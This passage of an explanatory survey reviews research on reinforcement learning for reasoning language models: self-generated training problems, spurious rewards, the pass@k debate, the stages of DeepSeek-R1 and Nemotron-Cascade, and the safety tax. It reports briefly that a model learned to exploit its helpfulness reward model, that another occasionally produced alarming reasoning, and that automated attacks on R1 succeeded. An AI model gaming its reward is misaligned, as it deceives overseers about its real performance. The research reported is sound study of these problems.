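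More data can make the collapse worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains this by distinguishing parameters that affect one problem from parameters that affect all of them, such as a general leaning towards some value. Each problem adds a small push to the shared parameters, and with enough problems those pushes outweigh what the model learns about any one of them. But sharpening on some problems can also help on others, in which case adding data may no longer cause collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also finds early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, which may partly explain why the *TTRL* runs held up.

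A model generally can't detect that its majority answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into two parts. One comes from chance differences between samples, and more careful weighting can reduce it. The other comes from the answer the model would favour even with unlimited samples, and nothing inside the model reveals whether that answer is right. That information has to come from an outside source, such as a Python interpreter for a certain kind of problem.

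### Problems that the model writes for itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed both human-written problems and answers from the training. One model plays two roles, a proposer that writes small programming puzzles and a solver that attempts them. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The program, input and output make up a puzzle with a known answer, even if the model couldn't have worked it out itself.

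Take a program that doubles a number and adds 1, with the input 3 and the output 7. Hiding a different piece gives a different puzzle:

- Given the program and the 3, the solver predicts the output.
- Given the program and the 7, it finds an input that produces 7. Python runs the program on the solver's input, so any input that works is acceptable.
- Given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, it writes the program. Python tests the result on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

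The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. The proposer gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.75. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for puzzles that the solver can solve but rarely does. This automates the work of matching problems to the model, which takes so much effort elsewhere.

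The researchers supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Training raised the combined average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a version of Qwen specialised in programming, on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. ORZ, the best earlier model in the comparison, scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 human-curated problems. The mathematics score alone rose by 15.2 points, although the model had practised only on code.

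That comparison favours the new method, because ORZ started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B. *Absolute Zero* reached about 46.8% from the same model, so ORZ did better with its human problems. Models trained on mathematics problems also scored higher in mathematics, with 41.6% for ORZ and 45.8% for PRIME-Zero, against 39.1% for the best *Absolute Zero* model. It is fairer to conclude that, at this model size, self-made puzzles come close to matching tens of thousands of human ones.

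Training on "zero data" still took a fair amount of human work. The researchers chose the three kinds of puzzle, wrote the prompts, set the rule for the proposer's reward, and listed the software packages that programs may not use because they could damage the system. The method is also limited to questions that can be written as programs, since the interpreter has to settle them, and the researchers accept a program only if it gives the same output when run twice. As in the earlier experiments, Llama gained less. Llama-3.1-8B went from 16.0% to 19.2%, compared with 20.5% after training on human problems. It also occasionally wrote chains of thought that alarmed the researchers, who call this an "uh-oh moment" and ask for work on safer training.

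*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) works without a code interpreter. It trains two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes questions near the limit of what the other copy can do, and a solver whose most common answer to each question is treated as correct. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had gained 3.81 points on the general tests and OctoThinker-3B, a Llama derivative, had gained 3.65. The method can cover subjects that code can't check, but without an outside check, the majority answer can be wrong. According to *LongZero* (2026), researchers have since extended self-generated training to games and agents.

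### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

All of these experiments assume that the reward carries some information about what is right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested that assumption by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or none. The first version of their paper lists the gains on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
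|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 27.1 |
| The right answer to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

On this model and test, random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain that training on correct answers did. Majority voting beat random rewards by 5.7 points, and correct answers beat them by 7.7. These margins matter when judging a claim that some method nearly matches training on human labels.

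Random rewards can still push a model in a particular direction, which Shao and colleagues attribute to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one step may move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% either way, and the model gives a token a probability of 0.9. Clipping stops downward pushes at 0.72, but it never stops upward ones, because their limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. For a token at 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, and both can take effect. Random rewards push up as often as they push down, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes on likely tokens and none of the upward ones, so on balance the model does more of what it already did most.

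One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is writing out a solution as Python code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training on spurious rewards. Answers in this style are more often correct, so the score goes up. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, have no comparably useful habit to amplify, and spurious rewards often did not raise their scores.

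Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen's pretraining text included the benchmark's problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to this. It repeated the experiments with random and inverted rewards, and on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have leaked, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the network's internals and argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) partly disagrees. It trained on datasets missing from the published list of Qwen2.5-Math's sources, and considers its results free of contamination. It also argues that clipping under random rewards mostly changes how varied the model's output is. These explanations can all be partly true, and in each of them the useful content was in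 the model before training with rewards began.

Starting scores are also a problem, because they differ between papers even for the same model on the same test. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 46.7% on MATH-500 in *TTRL*, 51.0% in the one-example paper and 64.2% in *Absolute Zero*. The 17.5-point difference must come from prompts, sampling and grading, and it is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in a series of reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They argue that training for better reasoning should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several model families and running random rewards as a control. That seems right, and would have prevented much confusion if it had been standard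 practice in early 2025.

### Does training add abilities or bring them out?

These results suggest that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the model had already acquired from text. If so, people contribute most through the pretraining data, long before the verifier is involved. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this interpretation directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Several of them, including Andrew Zhao and Gao Huang, also worked on *Absolute Zero*, so they were not hostile to the method.

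Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 0.02, and by the usual standard it can't solve the problem. But its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 0.99, so it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. In some sense, then, the model has the ability.

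Suppose the base model has two such problems, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average pass@1 rises from 0.02 to 0.45, which looks like a large improvement. But the average pass@256 falls from 0.99 to 0.50, because the trained model will never solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in almost every test. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly Qwen2.5 and one Llama, with versions that others had trained by RLVR. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

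Some of the right answers could be lucky guesses. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. The researchers therefore read the working behind right answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out an unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Coding results followed the same pattern, and passing a full set of tests by guessing is very hard. This is decent evidence against luck, although half a dozen AIME problems is a small sample.

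They also measured, on two AIME problems, how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. Those answers were about as likely as the base model's own more typical ones. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts. Imitating a stronger model evidently added new abilities, which RLVR did not do on these tests. RLVR also failed to bring out all of the base model's existing ability. With each of six training algorithms, the trained model's score on its first attempt was more than 40 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts.

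Pass@k is a reasonable tool for studying where the ability came from, which is the dispute here, but pass@256 is arguably the wrong standard for practical use. Someone who needs a proof or a working program wants it in one or a few attempts, and a model that finds the answer once in 256 tries is of little use unless something can pick out the right try. Raising the chance of success from 2% to 90% is a large practical gain even if no new ability appears.

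### Replies to the pass@k result

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts a lucky guess as much as a sound solution, and that hundreds of attempts will include many lucky guesses. Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. By that standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every number of attempts they tried. There were too many traces to read by hand, so they had a language model grade them, and their result depends on that grader being reliable. If it is, RLVR makes sound reasoning more common even though it doesn't reward the reasoning itself. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) disputes that any such improvement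 is guaranteed.

*ProRL* (2025) objects that the training was too short and too narrow. NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept a drift penalty but periodically reset the reference model to the current one, so that the penalty wouldn't keep holding the model near its starting point. The trained model beat its starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. Mathematics and code, where Yue and colleagues ran most of their tests, may be the subjects in which pretraining leaves the least to learn.

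*ProRL*, however, started from a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, and DeepSeek-R1 had learned from human writing. *ProRL* therefore doesn't show that reasoning can arise without human text.

The dispute continued in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes an intermediate position, that reinforcement learning contributes a few decisions the base model would not make. If so, both sides have been describing the same thing, since a trace could consist almost entirely of steps that are likely under the base model and still depend on one or two that are not.

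### What the pretraining text already contained

Experiments on Qwen or Llama can't settle this question, because outsiders don't know exactly what text those models were trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models from scratch on synthetic problems. They built each problem from known basic operations, so they could control what a model had seen before reinforcement learning and how many steps it had learned to combine.

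Under these conditions, RLVR added real ability, measured by pass@128, when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Problems that were already easy led only to sharpening, and problems far out of reach produced no improvement. The model could transfer a skill to a new setting, such as the same arithmetic in a different kind of story, only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. The study also tested mid-training, an intermediate stage in which a model continues to learn from text chosen to suit the later tasks. With the same total computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did better than reinforcement learning alone.

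This reconciles much of the dispute. Yue and colleagues could find no new ability while *ProRL* found some because they tested models at different distances from the limit of what those models already knew. Synthetic problems are much tidier than web text, so the result may not carry over exactly, but the need for some earlier exposure is consistent with nearly all the other evidence here.

*Absolute Zero* provides a small natural experiment on the same point, with two versions of Qwen that were given no outside problems during reinforcement learning. The coding version began 3.6 points behind the plain one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The main difference was that the coding version had already been trained on extra code, much of it written by human programmers.

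Self-checking, the behavior most associated with reasoning models, also appears before training with rewards begins. Wang and colleagues counted the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" and found that the base Qwen model already used them. Yue and colleagues found long, reflective chains of thought among the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, though they had to draw 2,048 samples.

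Similarly, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no example traces, but *DeepSeek-R1* states that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been trained on many reasoning traces because its pretraining text included a large amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek also found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not deliberately add such material in the last phase of pretraining, but that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

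## What does preference tuning add to a reasoning model, and at what stage?

R1-Zero was strong at mathematics but made a poor assistant. Its traces mixed Chinese with English, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions because its rewards covered only reasoning tasks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares each answer with another model's, R1-Zero won 24.7% of the comparisons. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model DeepSeek had already built from the same base model, won 70.0%.

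To address this, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in several stages and used preference rewards only near the end. Other developers have done preference tuning first or mixed it with RLVR.

### The four stages of DeepSeek-R1

R1 is not a further-trained R1-Zero. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, the team went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. In the cold start, the base model learned to imitate thousands of traces in a conversational style. DeepSeek calls the result Dev1.
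2. In the first round of reinforcement learning, Dev1 practised reasoning problems with a verifier, much as R1-Zero had, with a small extra reward for keeping each trace in one language. This produced Dev2.
3. For a second round of SFT, the model from stage 2 answered a large set of reasoning questions several times each, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 of the correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general work, many of them reused from the training of DeepSeek-V3. Training on this data produced Dev3.
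4. The second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. The first 1,300 used only reasoning problems and rule-based rewards. The last 400 also included general requests, which reward models scored. The result was R1.

The third stage started again from V3-Base and trained it to imitate Dev2's answers, so Dev3 learned to reason without any reinforcement learning of its own. It scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 74.0% for Dev2. DeepSeek had removed wrong answers and traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, so the answers Dev3 learned from were presumably better than Dev2's average.

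### What changed at each stage

In the table below, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. In ArenaHard, as in AlpacaEval, a language model compares answers. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and the Codeforces rating is on the scale that the programming site uses for its contestants. The other figures are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
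|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage of training, from Dev3 to R1, added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, which test open-ended answers, but only 1.7 on AIME and 0.3 on GPQA, which test reasoning. Most of that stage was ordinary reasoning practice, so the difference between the two models isn't the effect of preference rewards alone. But the first round of reinforcement learning, which had no preference rewards, raised AIME by 15 points and AlpacaEval by only 5.7, and ArenaHard fell by 3.8. More reasoning practice therefore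 probably doesn't explain the large gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard in the last stage.

DeepSeek calls the last stage's gains in mathematics and code marginal. That's fair for mathematics, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage. The most likely cause is the 1,300 steps of reasoning training.

There is also some reason to discount the ArenaHard gain. DeepSeek-V3 judged the preference pairs for R1's helpfulness training using a prompt that followed ArenaHard's format. R1 was therefore trained on the judgments of a model with much the same instructions as the test's judge, though the test used a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place in the style-adjusted ranking in January 2025 with OpenAI's o1 and one of Google's Gemini models. But those votes compare R1 with other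 companies' models, so they can't show how much the last stage contributed.

Preference rewards also weren't the main source of instruction-following. After the cold start alone, Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval, and the second round of SFT added another 6. The final R1 scored 83.3%, still below DeepSeek-V3's 86.1%.

R1-Zero still beats the final R1 on GPQA, and on CNMO by more than 9 points. Preference tuning is unlikely to be the cause, because both gaps were slightly wider before the last stage. DeepSeek says the small cold-start dataset partly degraded Dev1's reasoning. But Dev1 had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and the base model had scored only 15.6% on AIME, so it had learned a great deal from a few thousand traces. Response length may also have mattered, since R1's first round of reinforcement learning used the original token limit, which DeepSeek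 had doubled late in the R1-Zero run.

### Why the preference stage was short

DeepSeek scored the response to each general request with one of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, the part addressed to the user, because DeepSeek wanted to reward useful answers while interfering with the reasoning as little as possible. The safety model scored the reasoning trace as well, because harmful content can appear in either part.

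Hiding the trace from the helpfulness reward model keeps that model from penalizing a clumsy trace directly, but training can still change the trace as a side effect. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response, so a summary that scores well also reinforces the trace before it.

A more serious problem was that the model learned to exploit the helpfulness score. DeepSeek published curves from a training run in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. It attributes this to biases in the reward model. The reward model was trained entirely on non-reasoning questions, so its score was unlikely to reflect a loss of programming skill.

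DeepSeek used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps because it found that more steps with them could lead to this kind of reward hacking. The figure of 400 seems to have been a cautious choice and not a measured optimum. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek relied mainly on supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

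### Preference tuning before everything else

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used nearly the opposite arrangement in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and used an updated DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for SFT. They then ran five successive rounds of reinforcement learning, starting with RLHF, followed by rounds on instruction-following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair.

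The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model that always writes a trace. LiveCodeBench uses recent programming contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified uses bugs from real software projects.

| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
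| Instruction-following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Competitive programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

RLHF accounted for 10.6 of the 14.7 points the model gained on LiveCodeBench, although the RLHF prompts included no mathematics or programming. The training round for competitive programming added only 2.9 points.

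Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter, less repetitive answers. After SFT, models of this size tend to write long-winded answers, and in 15 to 20% of AIME attempts they did not finish within 32,000 tokens. An unfinished answer scores zero, even if the reasoning so far is sound.

RLHF shortened the reasoning traces even though the reward model, as in R1, normally scored only the final summary. The researchers capped every answer at about 12,000 tokens. If the model was still reasoning when it reached the cap, there was no summary to score, so the reward model received the whole unfinished text. Its training data contained no such fragments, and it usually gave them low scores. The reasoning model therefore learned to finish sooner.

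The length limit, rather than human preferences, may explain much of this effect. In a separate experiment on an older 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues compared reward models of different sizes. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, led to AIME 2025 scores about 3 points higher than the smallest, with 7 billion, but the difference on programming tests was under 1 point. If better judgment of answers hardly affects programming scores, the programming gain may come mostly from brevity. A run with the same length limit and no preference scores would settle the question.

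Shortening answers is still a reversal for RLHF. Lambert notes that early RLHF made answers longer on average as a side effect, for small gains in preference rankings. Answers grew longer again with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, because the trained model could score higher by writing more. Answer lengths were much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

The size of the reward model also affected how long RLHF could safely run. With the smallest reward model, training became unstable after about 350 steps. The researchers extended this to 950 by changing how they averaged the loss and by limiting extreme scores. With the largest, they needed neither change and trained for around 800 steps, while mathematics and programming scores rose. That is twice as many steps as DeepSeek allowed, though the counts are not exactly comparable because the two projects used different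 batch sizes.

DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1, with 671 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain DeepSeek's trouble. Size relative to the model being trained may matter, since NVIDIA's reward model was nine times as large as the model it was used to train, while DeepSeek's was no larger. This is a guess, and the two groups also used different preference data.

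Both groups used the reward model only for problems that a verifier could not grade. In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues left mathematics prompts in the RLHF data, and the AIME 2025 score dropped by 2%.

### Combining a preference score with a check

RLHF lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, from 66.3% to 45.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that the answers their reward model favoured could conflict with strict constraints, and that some RLHF prompts resembled those in the test. A person may well prefer a detailed 350-word summary to a thin 290-word one, even if the instruction set a limit of 300 words.

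Training with a verifier alone has the opposite fault. It gives full marks to any summary under 300 words, however bad, and in early experiments this lowered the ArenaHard score. The researchers therefore combined the two signals for the model that always reasons:

reward = 0 if the answer breaks the constraint

reward = 1 + 1 / (1 + e^−z) if the answer meets it

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer's preference score exceeds the average for its group. An answer that meets the constraint earns 1.5 if its preference score is average, 1.73 if it is one standard deviation above average, and 1.27 if it is one below. An answer that breaks the constraint, such as a 301-word summary, earns 0 whatever its preference score. With this reward, the IFEval score rose to 83.3% and the ArenaHard score fell by only 3.6 points.

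Most of the gain from RLHF on ArenaHard survived the rest of the training. The score rose from 71.7% after SFT to 89.9% after RLHF, and ended at 85.8%. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is less prone than SFT to erase earlier skills, because the model trains on its own answers and keeps producing earlier behaviours that still earn a reward. They expect trouble mainly where two rewards conflict on similar prompts, for instance if one favours brevity and the other detailed steps.

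### Where other developers put preference tuning

The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 Think, its November 2025 reasoning model, in the same order as *Tülu 3*, using SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Putting RLVR last lets a developer extend it for as long as it helps. The institute did this for Olmo 3.1 Think, which Lambert reports came from a final run of nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. A preference stage like DeepSeek's, which had to stop after 400 steps, could not be extended this way.

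According to Lambert in *Lecture 5* of his course on RLHF, Alibaba trained its large Qwen3 models with a multi-stage recipe like R1's, ending with reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of general tasks. The smaller Qwen3 models instead learned from the larger ones. Qwen3 also let users switch between long reasoning and immediate answers within one model, which Lambert says most laboratories found difficult to train.

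Alibaba later went back to separate models for the two modes. Wang and colleagues point out that its dedicated reasoning models did much better than the combined models had in reasoning mode. This may suggest that training a model to be a pleasant, quick assistant limits how well it reasons. But NVIDIA's combined 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.1% on AIME 2025 and 71.1% on LiveCodeBench, almost the same as the reasoning-only version, and it followed instructions better.

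NVIDIA split each RLHF batch evenly between responses with reasoning on and responses with reasoning off. In a comparison that started from the same model and changed only this split, the even mixture beat training in either mode alone. It did so even on ArenaHard, AIME and LiveCodeBench, where the model ran with reasoning on, so preference tuning on quick answers evidently improved long ones too.

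Developers can also train skills separately instead of choosing a single order for all of them. For MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, Xiaomi trained a specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, code or search, and then combined them in one student model. The student writes an answer, and the specialist for that domain provides a training signal for every token. This signal shows where in the answer the student went wrong, while a verifier only checks whether the whole answer passes. Lambert describes the student as matching the strongest specialist in every domain. Specialists trained separately can't damage each other's skills, so any conflict appears only when the developer combines them.

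By 2026 the two kinds of training were less clearly separated. In his lecture, which covers models released up to April 2026, Lambert says that developers now mix several kinds of reward in the same training, and that a clean separation of RLHF from RLVR is useful for teaching but rare in practice. One of his 2026 examples is Trinity-Large-Thinking, a model for long tasks with tools from the American company Arcee, which went through SFT and reinforcement learning. He lists the stages of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, as SFT, RLVR in many environments, and RLHF. If they took place in that order, preference tuning came last, and NVIDIA hasn't settled on doing RLHF first.

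### Does the order matter?

Comparing these models can't answer this question because they started from different base models and used different data, reward models and amounts of computing power. R1's stage table uses one base model throughout, but it covers only one ordering of the training stages.

Wang and colleagues did try several orders in their own project:

- In an early version, they ran mathematics and programming first, followed by RLHF and instruction-following. They changed this because a model that had already gone through RLHF began mathematics training with a higher score and needed far fewer steps.
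- They swapped RLHF and instruction-following for the model with two modes, and report "much worse results".
- They skipped instruction-following and went directly from RLHF to mathematics, which gave very similar results.

These comparisons are the most relevant because the researchers used the same family of models and much the same data. But they describe the outcomes without giving scores, and they were changing the recipe during development, so it is hard to know whether the early version did worse because of the order of its stages or because other parts were unfinished.

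In one reported result, mathematics training brought five different 8-billion-parameter checkpoints to around 90% on AIME 2024 within 500 steps. If different starting points lead to about the same score, the order of training stages may matter less for the final mathematics score than for how much training is needed to reach it.

The order of stages probably matters more for skills that a stage damages by accident. RLHF lowered the NVIDIA model's IFEval score by 20.8 points, and a later stage with a verifier raised it above its earlier level. If RLHF had come last, the finished model would have kept the damage. But because RLHF came first, the model gradually lost about 4 points on ArenaHard afterward. DeepSeek put preference rewards last and had no later stage to repair any damage, so it needed to keep them brief and continue the reasoning practice alongside them. Neither *DeepSeek-R1* nor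 *Nemotron-Cascade* runs a proper test of order, which would train one model on the same data in both orders, for the same number of steps, and publish every score.

### What safety tuning costs

Developers also use this part of training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and here the order has a clearer downside. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a model that had learned to reason by imitating traces, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. They tried one dataset that pairs each harmful question with a short stock trace and an immediate refusal, and another, from SafeChain, with long traces that lead to a refusal.

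They measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500, and had a moderation model count the harmful answers to 1,000 unseen questions.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long-trace refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

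Reasoning training made the model much more willing to give harmful answers. Fine-tuning it on short refusals, which took ten minutes on eight GPUs, removed almost all of these answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Reasoning training may therefore undo safety tuning that comes before it, while safety tuning that comes afterwards may undo the gains in reasoning.

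The size of that loss is partly due to the method. Huang and colleagues used SFT only on refusals, with no reasoning problems to help the model retain its reasoning ability. Every example in the first dataset also had the same kind of short trace, so the model was learning to think briefly as well as to refuse. They also count harmful answers rather broadly. One of their illustrative questions asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word.

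Results for two other reasoning models are mixed. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because SafeChain's traces came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled the distilled model's own. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA after the same training, yet its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so losing accuracy doesn't always make a model safer. SafeChain's developers had reported that their data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce this.

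*DeepSeek-R1* offers some evidence that safety training need not weaken reasoning. R1's last 400 training steps included safety rewards alongside rewards for correct answers, and its AIME and GPQA scores were no lower at the end of the stage than at the beginning. Mixing the two kinds of reward may have prevented a decline, but the scores may also have held up because the training did little to make R1 safer. DeepSeek rates R1's safety without outside filters as moderate and comparable to that of a GPT-4o model from May 2024, and Huang and colleagues cite a study in which automated attacks on R1 succeeded every time.

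*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several later attempts to reduce the loss, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a study in which shorter safety traces gave a better balance of safety and reasoning. But in *Safety Tax* the short traces harmed reasoning by far the most, so trace length can't be the only factor.

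*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such remedies help but leave a slight loss. The problem is older than reasoning models. The survey cites earlier work in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and in which merging models was the best remedy tested. However, the survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, so its definition rules out a tax of zero.

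*SAVeR²* (2026) uses a definition that leaves the matter open:

safety tax = the larger of 0 and (reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it)

By this measure, s1.1-32B lost 30.9 points of reasoning accuracy with the short refusals and 7.1 with the long ones. *SAVeR²* first uses a round of SFT to teach the model to reason about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty and trains on them with several verifiable rewards. The paper claims this improves safety without weakening general ability. That would fit the results from R1 and the argument of Wang and colleagues that reinforcement learning erases less than imitation does. Confirming it would require training the same model on the same harmful questions by both methods and comparing the accuracy lost at an equal level of safety.

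## Who judges the answers now, and what are people paid to do?

A language model judged all 66,000 pairs of answers used in R1's preference stage. A developer can therefore do preference tuning without collecting any new human preferences. Yet the companies that recruit people to train AI report rapid growth. Many of their recruits now write problems, ideal answers and grading criteria, whereas earlier contractors mostly rated answers.

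### How DeepSeek made its preference pairs

DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team randomly assigned the answers to positions A and B, because a model used as a judge may favour one position, and then averaged the four scores. To exclude near-ties, the team kept a pair only if the two answers' scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour longer answers.

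Random ordering cancels position bias on average, but not within every pair. If DeepSeek drew the order independently each time, one pair in eight (2 × (1/2)^4) had the same order in all four judgments. In those pairs, a bias towards position A can't be distinguished from a preference for the answer in it. Keeping only pairs with large differences may even make these pairs more likely to be kept. Showing each order exactly twice would have avoided this with the same number of judgments.

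*DeepSeek-R1* does not state whether people or a model labelled the 106,000 answers used to train the safety reward model. DeepSeek used a model to choose between answers, but people still wrote and checked examples. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, a model imitated their rewriting on a larger scale, and people then checked the results. Some of the helpfulness prompts came from users who had agreed to share their data.

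### Replacing labels with written rules

Models first replaced human judges in safety training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 16 principles and had a model answer harmful requests, criticise each answer using one of the principles, and rewrite it. They fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Next, they showed a model two answers to the same prompt, asked which better fitted a given principle, and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as the label.

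The final preference data combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons produced without human labelers and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by humans.

Besides costing less, written principles make the labeling criteria easier to inspect. Anyone can read 16 principles, but it is hard to tell from a contractor's choices what the contractor was looking for. A developer who wants a different policy can edit a sentence and have the model relabel everything. But if the model misreads a principle, it will probably do so throughout the dataset, while one careless contractor affects only a small part.

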